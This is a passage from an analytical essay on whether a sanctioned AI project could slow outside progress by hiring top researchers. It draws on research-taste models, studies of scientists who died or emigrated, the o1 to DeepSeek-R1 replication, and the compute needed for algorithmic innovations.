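In a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which Epoch AI mentions, researchers search for ideas independently, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of findable ideas that remain. Each additional researcher of the same quality therefore adds exponentially less. Suppose that all the superstars together would find 95% of the ideas within their reach. If the project hired 70% of them, the remaining 30% would still find 59% of those ideas, so outsiders would lose about 38% of what the superstars would have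 found. If top researchers overlap this much, the project would have to hire nearly all of them to slow outsiders severely. The model probably overstates the overlap, since researchers have different interests and can agree to work on different things, but there must be some.

### How unequal is research taste?

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. It is probably the ability that labs outside the project would miss most, because coding help is easier to find and a lab can't recover the computing time it used on a bad experiment.

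The AI Futures Project, which designed the US–China agreement described earlier, has a model that forecasts how AI systems will speed up AI research. The AI Futures Model treats research effort as average taste, meaning the value a researcher gets from each experiment they choose, multiplied by the rate at which researchers can carry out experiments. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This ratio doesn't cover differences in how many experiments each researcher gets to run, and the model applies it to researchers at a leading AI project, who are already a select group.

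The model also assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each step of one standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, here about 1.5. Under this assumption, the top 5% of researchers have only about 11% of the total taste, and their average is 2.4 times the average of everyone else. If they all left, the average taste of those remaining would be about 6% lower than before. In this model, that would slow progress by about 6%, plus a little more because fewer people would be doing the work.

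The evidence for these numbers is thin. The modellers say that some of their parameters are intuitive guesses. For taste, they have a survey of twelve people, which one of the modellers says to take with a huge grain of salt. The answers fit the assumption that each standard deviation is worth about the same near the top as in the middle. The ratio between the two was 1.01 if respondents were thinking of a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. This is some support for the shape of the distribution, but twelve responses are too few to settle whether the right multiple is 3.7 or 10. Researchers also don't fully agree on which ideas are good. When Anthropic asked researchers to score pairs of research proposals, a second researcher preferred the same proposal as the first 83% of the time.

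A more important objection is that the model takes a simple average of research taste over everyone in the company. The best researchers often set the direction for everybody else, so their taste should get more weight than other people's. The modellers agree, and say they meant to change the averaging but didn't get to it.

The correction could be large. Suppose the top 5% of researchers choose half of a lab's experiments. If they leave and their colleagues choose every experiment, the lab gets about 41% less value from the same chips, compared with 6% under the simple average. So a fairly small difference in taste could matter a lot if labs already let the people with the best taste make most of the decisions. Some labs surely do, although nobody has measured to what extent.

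### Differences between companies

It might be easier to measure what whole companies achieve. Mertens and colleagues used the 809 language models mentioned earlier to try to separate the effect of a company's own methods from that of its computing power. They converted each model's MMLU-Pro score to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, after correcting for guessing), then ran a regression on the model's training compute, release period and developer. They attributed any variation the regression didn't explain to the individual model.

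A company's advantage can be expressed in terms of compute by comparing two coefficients. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79. Microsoft's models had log-odds 1.41 higher than models from small developers with the same compute and release period. Dividing 1.41 by 0.79 gives 1.78, so Microsoft's advantage was equivalent to using 10^1.78, or about 60, times as much compute. This kind of comparison underlies the widely quoted finding that some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others.

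That figure is relative to small developers, many of them non-profits, so it doesn't measure the gap between leading companies. DeepSeek was only an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage. OpenAI's is about 10x, but its standard error allows for anything from 0.2x to more than 500x. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside guesses of the training compute for many of these companies' models.

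Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. With the effects of developer, release period and compute removed, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

Even so, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, because it grew so much. The best model in the last period of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best in the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its log-odds score was 2.5 higher. Extra compute added 2.9, methods shared by the whole field 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. Lower efficiency subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

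Outsiders need to reach a given capability with few chips, and company methods look much more important for this in the same study. Company-specific advantages contributed slightly more than shared progress did (0.8 against 0.7 in log-odds) to the 50-fold fall in the compute that major developers needed for a modest score. So the finding that compute dominates at the frontier is not a good reason to think that outsiders could manage without skilled people.

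A company's advantage need not come from its best researchers. The "secret sauce" that Mertens and colleagues describe includes high-quality datasets, good engineering and access to stronger models to learn from. For example, Nvidia made Minitron, the smallest model from a major developer to reach that modest score, by cutting down a larger model and then distilling from the original. Nvidia would still have had the larger model if its best researchers had resigned.

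The 41-fold spread within companies also makes it harder to credit a company's efficiency to its staff as a whole, since the same company produced both efficient and inefficient models. Different teams may have built them, and some models may have been meant for a purpose that this test doesn't measure. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It also estimates a single advantage for each company for all of 2022 to 2025, so it couldn't detect a decline after important people left. Evidence on whether such declines happened would help most here.

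### From head count to share of effort

The evidence so far can be turned into the quantity that the hiring argument needs, the quality-weighted share. Suppose the project hires a fraction *h* of all researchers, and each of them contributes *k* times as much as the average of the rest. Their share of total effort is

share = *hk* / (*hk* + 1 − *h*)

In a community of 20,000, in line with Scher's "tens of thousands", hiring the top 1,000 makes *h* 0.05. The table gives the share for several values of *k*. The last column shows how fast outside progress would be just after the hiring, using the model from the previous section with λ at 0.5.

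| Basis for *k* | Contribution relative to the rest (*k*) | Share of effort hired | Outside speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model's figure for taste | 2.4 | 11% | 94% |
| Assumption | 5 | 21% | 89% |
| Lotka's law, at most 100 papers each | 14 | 43% | 76% |
| Assumption | 20 | 51% | 70% |
| Assumption | 100 | 84% | 40% |

It seems most plausible that each top researcher contributes 5 to 20 times as much as the average of the rest. The figure for research taste is probably too low, since it compares people who already work at a leading project and ignores the influence of those who set directions. Publication and citation counts give multiples of 14 to 17, but they also reflect luck, fashion and shared credit. Only pay gives a multiple near 100, and the superstar effect is a good reason not to read pay ratios as ratios of contribution. With a multiple of 5 to 20, 1,000 well-chosen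 people, or 5% of the community, would account for between a fifth and a half of the research effort. The other 19,000 could easily account for most of the field's effort.

The last column is calculated as if people were the only input to research. In the middle case of the previous section, compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. If that is right and outsiders keep their chips, losing half of their human effort would slow them to 89% of their old speed instead of 70%.

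The project also has to choose the right people. Suppose *k* is 20, but only half of the 1,000 people it hires belong to the true top 1,000, and the others are average. Its share then falls from 51% to 27%. Mistakes like this seem likely if the project chooses people mainly by their past papers and salaries.

The result also depends on who else counts as a researcher. If the community is all 70,000 conference attendees and *k* is still 20, the same 1,000 people account for only 22% of the effort. But most of the extra 50,000 probably contribute little to frontier methods. Including them would lower the average contribution of everyone outside the top 1,000 and raise *k*, so the true share would not fall as far as 22%.

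The same formula can test the belief that fewer than 150 people are critical. For 150 people to do half the work of a 5,000-person industry, each would have to contribute 32 times as much as an average colleague. Under the AI Futures Model's assumptions about taste, the top 150 would have about 7% of the total. It is hard to believe that individual ability differs by a factor of 32. A gap that large is more plausible for someone who decides what hundreds of other people work on, but then part of the contribution comes from the position, which the lab can give to someone else.

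## What happens to a field when its leading scientists leave

A field may be able to replace much of what its best people contributed, just as a lab can fill a departed researcher's position. Even if 1,000 top researchers do half of the useful work in AI, their colleagues might have had most of the same ideas a few months later. Hiring the 1,000 would then delay most of that progress elsewhere by only a few months. The slowdown depends on how much would be missing or late without the top researchers, which can be much less than they contribute.

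### Discoveries made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted patent applications for the telephone at almost the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* mentions a list of nearly 150 such coincidences that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if several people make it independently, and a singleton if only one does. A multiple probably didn't depend on any one person. If Bell had taken up another career, Gray would have patented the telephone with almost no delay.

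The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), where he held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the unusual cases that need explaining. On this view, most singletons would have been multiples if one scientist hadn't published before the others got there. One of Merton's better arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke relays it, is that scientists care a great deal about priority, and they would have no reason to hurry if they didn't expect someone else to make the same discovery soon.

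Once a discovery is in print, nobody can check who else would have made it. Lists of multiples (discoveries made independently by two or more scientists) show that they happen, but not how often. Merton (1963) recommended studying multiples, but according to *Idea Twins*, hardly anyone has done so since.

The most relevant of Merton's examples is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist who left many discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. Outsiders are in roughly the same position when a project keeps its results secret. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, but Georg Ohm did not publish it until 1827. Physics had few researchers then, so a 46-year delay is unlikely in AI. But even if outsiders are certain to make the same discoveries eventually, they could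 make them too late to matter in a race of two or three years.

Multiples are also weak evidence of what happens when many people leave at once. Suppose ten groups are working on a problem, each equally likely to solve it in any given month. Removing one group makes the average wait 11% longer, while removing eight makes it five times as long. A sanctioned project would try to hire rivals who are working on the same problem, as Bell and Gray were, so it could remove many groups at once.

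### Scientists who died

To measure how losing leading scientists affects a field, researchers need cases in which the scientists left for reasons unrelated to how the field was doing. If the scientists left because they expected the field to decline, researchers could wrongly attribute the decline to their departure.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed 5,267 medical school coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor was still alive. After a death, the coauthors' output fell by 5–8%, with papers in often-cited journals given more weight. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and output never recovered.

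The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than a useful contact. Those whose star had ties to grant panels did not lose more than the rest, and neither did those at the star's institution, but those who worked on the topics most similar to the star's did. The paper's text gives this last group's loss as 12.2%, though its regression coefficients add up to nearly 17%.

That study covers only people who had worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also covers people who had not. It examines 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died while still active, some suddenly and some after an illness. Each subfield consists of the papers that a library algorithm rated as similar in content to one of the star's recent papers. The comparison group is 31,142 subfields of stars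 who had not died.

In the subfields that lost a star, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5%, although that estimate is imprecise. A subfield in which the star used to write 5% of the papers would therefore have published about as many papers as if it had not lost the star.

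The increase in papers was largest among the most highly cited, and there was no increase among the least cited. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had not entered these subfields earlier because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. The stars were not keeping them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Newcomers mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, and fewer seem to have come where the star's collaborators were close-knit or controlled much of the funding.

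The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they must have done less work in other subfields. Science as a whole gains little from that shift, but it still counts as replacement in the hiring argument, because people who leave other specialties to work on training methods would speed up the progress that the project is meant to slow.

### Scientists who were dismissed or emigrated

Deaths remove one star at a time, but the Nazi government dismissed many scientists at once in 1933, which is closer to what a project would do by hiring. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed were no less productive after their department lost colleagues, even very good ones.

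Coauthors and students fared worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Peer effects in science* (2009), found that losing a coauthor of average quality lowered a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention this result, so it deserves a little less weight. Waldinger (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse because their professors had lost their posts.

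Departments as a whole also suffered, even though the colleagues who remained were individually no less productive. Losing 10% of its scientists caused a lasting drop of 0.2 standard deviations in a department's output, compared with a temporary drop of 0.05 from losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to wartime bombing. Losing stars did the most harm, because stars attract other good scientists. This matters for the earlier model, in which the delay depended heavily on how fast the outside community regrows. If good people join a field to work with the best people in it, hiring the best would both shrink the outside community and slow its growth.

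The departure of Soviet mathematicians is the closest match to the hiring proposal. *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) identified 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed. The emigrants were unusually good. They made up 9% of the total, but their averages per person imply that they wrote 16% of the papers published from 1982 to 1991 and received 35% of the citations. The citation share may be inflated because it counts only citations made from 2000 onwards, when the emigrants were probably better known abroad than those who had stayed.

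Borjas and Doran studied how the departures affected the mathematicians who stayed. Emigration was not random, so they used the fact that mathematicians with Jewish surnames were more than twice as likely to leave. A mathematician whose field had many Jewish members in the 1980s was about to lose many peers and could not have foreseen it.

When the people who had written 10% of the papers in a field left, each mathematician who stayed published about 7–8% more. That increase would have raised the remaining 90% of output to 96–97% of the old total. The field would therefore have lost 3–4% of its papers instead of 10%, with those who stayed making up about two-thirds of the loss. The invented example in the first section assumed that newcomers replace half of the lost effort, which left outsiders with a 21% loss. If they replaced two-thirds, the loss would be 14%.

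The two-thirds figure may be too optimistic. The method compares mathematicians who lost many peers with others who lost few, so it can't detect harm that affected all of them equally. Those who stayed published an average of 0.63 papers a year before 1992 and 0.45 afterwards, though the collapse of research funding must explain much of that drop. Some of the increase in heavily affected fields might also be due to journals having more space, but the same pattern appears in about forty leading international journals, where the departures would have freed very little space. A bigger problem is that paper counts don't measure discoveries, and the people who stayed may have filled the journals without replacing the best ideas.

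Losing collaborators reduced output here too, but only for the 5% of mathematicians who had the best coauthors. They published 8% less for every 10% of their coauthors who left. Losing an average coauthor made no clear difference.

### Why the results differ

| People left behind | What they lost | Change in their output |
|---|---|---|
| Coauthors of American life scientists | One star | 5–8% lower |
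| The star's collaborators, within the star's subfield | One star | 21% lower |
| Everyone else in the subfield | One star | 9% higher |
| Scientists in German departments | Colleagues, some of them very good | No change found |
| Soviet mathematicians in the same field | People who wrote 10% of its papers | 7–8% higher |
| Soviet mathematicians with the best coauthors | 10% of those coauthors | 8% lower |

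Borjas and Doran explain these mixed results by arguing that excellent researchers give ideas to the people they work with, but compete with others on the same topic for jobs, funds and attention. When such a researcher leaves, close collaborators mostly lose a source of ideas, while everyone else mostly faces less competition.

Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) found that when Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, Americans who worked on the same topics became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The arrivals' own papers roughly made up for this, but there was no sign that total output grew much. Borjas and Doran's *Cognitive Mobility* also found that Americans moved away from the fields that received the most Soviet mathematicians.

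In chemistry, by contrast, Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention* that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who had fled Germany. The refugees increased patenting by attracting new inventors to these fields, not by making existing inventors more productive.

A likely reason for the difference is that American mathematics in the 1990s had a limited number of jobs, so one person's gain was often another's loss, whereas industrial chemistry had room to grow. AI has been much more like chemistry, with money and people coming in quickly. When a growing field loses its stars, it also loses the newcomers they would have attracted. But if governments froze the number of chips that outsiders could have, AI outside the project would be more like mathematics. Researchers would compete for a fixed amount of experimental compute,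 and each departure would free some for others.

### Alive, but out of reach

Researchers who joined the project would keep working, but only for the project. If it stopped them from sharing what they know, their former coauthors and students would lose about as much as if the researchers had died. If they could still share what they know, they might help outsiders more than before, because they would learn more with access to far more chips.

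Newcomers may not take their place as readily as they did in biology. Outsiders entered those subfields once they no longer had to compete with a star, but a star who joins the project is still a competitor and is better equipped than before. Some people will see little point in working on a problem that the project has probably solved already. On the other hand, if the project publishes nothing, an academic outside it could still be the first to publish a new training method, and a company could still sell what it built using that method.

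Soviet and Western mathematicians were separated in a somewhat similar way for seventy years. From 1922 the Soviet government restricted travel, letters and foreign publication to varying degrees, and the two groups came to specialize in different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one on integral equations, and only 0.06 in statistics.

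Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to where a few founders happened to live. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold made Moscow a centre for several fields in which Americans did much less work than the size of their community would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott started a body of work on the topology of manifolds that Soviet mathematicians never reproduced. Some of these gaps remained in the 1980s, decades after the founding work, which is hard to reconcile with Merton's view. Politics and money explain part of the pattern (statistics was a dangerous subject in the Soviet Union because data there were sensitive), but they probably don't explain the gap in topology.

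So isolation seems to have changed which mathematics people did more than how much they did. A similar shift in AI research would seriously hinder outsiders trying to reach a dangerous capability only if they needed one particular idea. If several different improvements could each reduce the compute requirement by the same amount, outsiders could use whichever one they found.

Another reason to be careful with all of these studies is that frontier AI research needs expensive equipment. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to be more likely to take over where equipment is scarce, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research. Their results were similar in subfields with many large clinical trials, which are also expensive to run, but those estimates are imprecise.

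The other is timing. In the life sciences, newcomers took about five years to fully replace the work that collaborators stopped publishing, and the damage to coauthors also took years to appear. AI researchers publish much faster than biologists and don't have to wait for a three- to five-year grant to end, so both effects would probably come sooner. But in a two-year race, researchers outside the project might feel the loss of its recruits before anyone had properly replaced them.

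### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer, provide a test from AI itself. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for school students, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, said that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Its graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and when the model had more time to think. It also included a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. But OpenAI did not reveal the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the answers, and it hid the model's full reasoning from ordinary users,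 partly to protect its competitive advantage.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement, it released DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. By then OpenAI had an improved o1, which scored 79.2%. On the same day as DeepSeek-R1's release, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5%.

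Both companies published papers on their methods, which were surprisingly simple. DeepSeek got good results by checking only whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. With this training alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, and learned to write longer and longer working without anyone teaching it to. DeepSeek also tried two methods that many people had guessed o1 relied on: using a second model to grade each step of the working, which OpenAI had published research on in 2023, and searching through many possible next steps, as a chess program does. It reported that neither worked well. Moonshot also managed without them.

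Neither company could have copied this from the other's paper, so the details of the method were what Merton called a multiple. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some of their output. Even if DeepSeek did some distillation, that would not explain R1-Zero very well, because R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts.

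So outsiders reproduced a major advance in about four months without the people who had made it. This is strong evidence that they could do the engineering and fill in the missing details, but much weaker evidence that they would have had the idea as early on their own, because they knew from OpenAI that it worked.

DeepSeek's earlier work suggests that knowing this helped a lot. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The algorithm has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above average. It raised a small model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the training made the model give its correct answers more reliably, but did not seem to improve its underlying ability.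 They had the right algorithm, but no obvious reason to invest heavily in it until o1 came out.

Besides the announcement, the size of the model also changed. The earlier experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, while R1 was built on one with 671 billion, and reinforcement learning works better if the model can already solve some of the problems. Without the announcement, DeepSeek might still have tried the same training on its larger model, but it is impossible to say how much later.

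In November 2023, reporters described an OpenAI project called Q*, which Reuters later linked to the company's work on reasoning. If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI had been working on the method for at least ten months before announcing it, and nobody else released anything comparable in that time. After the announcement, competitors took four months to do so. This is only one case, and the reports about Q* were vague, but the timing fits the idea that choosing the direction was harder than following it.

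Suppose a lab has ten research directions that look equally promising, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. Testing them one at a time will take 5.5 tries on average, or 11 months. If a competitor's announcement shows which direction works, the lab needs only one try, or two months. The announcement substitutes for research taste, which outsiders would lack if the project had hired the people with the best judgement.

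A sanctioned project could therefore undo part of the effect of its hiring by showing what its models can do. MacAskill's plan would give some non-member countries restricted access to the models, and their researchers would learn a good deal even from that about which capabilities are possible. To get the full benefit of its hiring, the project would have to hide its successes as well as its methods. If it did, the four months needed to match o1 would be a poor guide to how quickly outsiders could progress. Ideas that outsiders came up with before any leading company had shown that they worked would be a better guide.

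## What academic and independent researchers contribute with little compute

Academics and hobbyists have been developing new training methods for years, mostly with few chips. They would make up much of the research community outside a sanctioned project, since the project would probably hire from the leading companies first. Progress without those companies' staff would depend partly on how many useful methods small groups develop, and on whether they can tell which methods are useful.

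### Universities after years of losing people to companies

The academic community is large. The ICLR conference received nearly 20,000 submissions in 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Company researchers wrote some of these papers, and many people submit more than one, so the figure doesn't measure the number of academic researchers. Still, no plausible round of hiring would leave the field short of people who can write a research paper.

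Companies pay much more than universities, so they have probably already hired away many of the best academic researchers, much as the project would. If top researchers are hard to replace, universities should have contributed less after companies started hiring heavily. This is only a partial test of the hiring argument because companies published much of what their recruits discovered, which a sanctioned project would not do.

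There is no good data on who moved or what they would have discovered if they had stayed. But we can use a list that Peter Barnett compiled for a different purpose to see where useful methods came from before and after they moved.

### Where the methods in two open models came from

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. It traces the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Their developers had described the training in unusual detail. From the reports on these models and on three earlier ones that they built on, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers used or cited as inspiration.

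For each innovation, Barnett then read the paper that introduced it and estimated the total number of operations in the paper's experiments, mostly by adding up the training runs. Barnett also estimated hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the chips could perform. The experiments in the Transformer paper, for example, used about 4×10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips.

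Some innovations need many chips but hardly any computing operations. A new way to split training across a thousand chips gives mathematically the same result as the old way, so researchers need to run it only briefly to see whether it is faster. One such method, PTD-P, needed hardware equivalent to nearly 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but no significant training run.

Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and that limiting total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have ruled out only about half. Eight H100s fit in a single server, so many university groups could work within the first limit.

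"About half" is probably too optimistic for a small group, though. Only 23 of the 36 entries include a figure for hardware, and 13 of those are clearly below eight H100s. The entries without a figure include most of the largest experiments, nine of which took more than 6×10²² operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of their full speed can do about 10²³ operations in a year, so the largest of these, Meta's work on predicting several words at once, would have taken them almost four years. A small group would also face the limits on hardware and operations together. If the limit on operations is 2×10²¹, close to GPT-2's total, only 12 of the 36 innovations clearly meet both, and two more probably do.

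The costs on the list also cover only the experiments reported in the papers. Failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would add to these costs, although researchers with fewer chips would presumably have used them more carefully.

The cost of developing innovations is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations needed grew about 2.5x a year and the hardware capacity used grew 2.1x, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only 1.3x. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A university that could afford half of past innovations should therefore expect to afford a smaller share of future ones.

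Barnett's appendix also gives the sector and country behind each innovation:

| Origin | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outside China | 23 | The Transformer; ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips |
| Universities | 7 | AdamW, long the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters; FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer |
| Chinese companies | 6 | Rotary position embedding, which tells a model where each word is in the text |
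| Independent researchers | 0 | |

Barnett thinks the list overstates China's share, because developers tend to cite their own work and five of the six Chinese innovations are DeepSeek's. The list also leaves out anything OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret, and all methods for the later phases of training.

Universities produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020 but only three of the 26 since then. Their share fell from 40% to 12% because companies produced many more innovations, several of which solved problems of training on thousands of chips, which universities don't have. The universities' output barely changed, with four innovations in six years and then three in five. One would also expect their share to fall if companies had hired many of the best academics, so the fall doesn't by itself show that such hiring slowed university research.

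Newcomers seem to have roughly replaced the people who left, at least in the number of useful methods they produced. This mildly weakens the hiring argument, but seven innovations is a very small sample. AI research also grew enormously over this period, so a constant output from universities probably means fewer useful methods per academic.

Companies were responsible for seven of the 12 innovations that clearly fall within both limits, including the Transformer. The experiments needed so few chips that a university could easily have afforded them, so companies probably got there first because of whom they employed and what those people knew about the practical problems. Hiring the right people away might have delayed these discoveries, which chip controls would not have prevented.

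The list also shows how much outsiders have relied on companies to publish. If a sanctioned project had employed everyone behind the 23 innovations from companies outside China and kept the results secret, Meta and DeepSeek would have lacked nearly two-thirds of the list until someone else made the same discoveries. As with o1, someone else would probably have made many of them fairly soon, so this is an upper limit on the loss. It is still much larger than any loss universities have suffered so far, because the academics who moved to Google or Meta kept publishing.

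### Gains that grow with scale

Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each innovation contributed to efficiency in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the innovations that could explain this gain.

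In their first experiments, the researchers trained a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

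Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for some other innovations that they could not easily test. These were about 2x for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These estimates bring the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and Transformers of many different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitting a curve to the best results of each design:

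loss = 1.9 + *a* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, *a* is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an α of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed the exponent.

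Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's compute increases tenfold.

The other scale-dependent innovation corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, favoured bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase both equally.

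Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3×10²² operations, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from the LSTM to the Transformer gave a gain of 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else they included 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. On a log scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the extrapolated progress, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

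This extrapolates a long way from experiments that took three days on eight old chips, since the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than their largest runs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. The two innovations account for most of the progress in either case, so the 88% share is more trustworthy than the 3,360x total.

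Algorithmic progress was much slower for small training runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they credit to hardware. Even a 76-fold gain over the eleven years is less than 1.5x a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain would take almost 12 years, compared with 4.2 years at the usual estimate of 3x a year.

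Twelve years is a poor forecast for outsiders because a group with a hundredth of the compute behind a modern frontier model could still train with far more than 10¹⁶ operations, and it would already have the Transformer. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models. But if outsiders' compute stopped growing, they would gain nothing more from old scale-dependent methods and would need new ideas to make further progress.

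*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful argument for groups on a fixed budget. It proves that on any test with a maximum score, these groups eventually come close to the frontier, even if the leaders spend exponentially more. However, the proof assumes that everyone benefits from the same improvements in algorithms and hardware. A project that hired the best researchers and kept their methods secret would be trying to make that assumption false.

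### Why an idea can be cheap to invent and expensive to confirm

Barnett concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think such limits could slow it substantially. These conclusions conflict less than they seem, because inventing a method usually takes far less compute than measuring how much it helps on a large model.

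Inventing the Transformer took little compute, and even small experiments show that it beats the LSTM. But nobody could have measured its full advantage with 4×10¹⁹ operations, because most of that advantage appears only in much larger models. Its inventors could publish a good result on translation and leave others to train those models.

The Chinchilla correction would have been much harder for a small group to discover. Its gain is only about 1.2x at 10²⁰ operations but 3.7x at 1.3×10²², according to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive. A researcher could easily dismiss the smaller gain as noise or bad tuning. The experiments behind the correction took about 10²³ operations in Barnett's data, some 2,600 times as many as those in the Transformer paper. The mistake it corrected also came partly from small experiments, because Kaplan's team had extrapolated from small models and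 had not counted some of the models' parameters.

In other cases a small experiment makes a method look better than it is. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested this for optimizers, the algorithms that decide how to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Many papers had reported optimizers 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues showed that changing just one setting in a commonly used AdamW recipe could make AdamW twice as fast. Many of the new optimizers had therefore outperformed only a badly tuned version of AdamW.

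In one study, researchers carefully tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers at four model sizes. The best of the others were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. One optimizer could also be ahead in the middle of training and behind at the end, so researchers can't save compute by stopping the comparisons early.

This university study used hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s. Academics can evidently do a lot to weed out bad ideas with that much compute, but they can't show whether a gain of 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters persists, grows or disappears in a model a hundred times larger.

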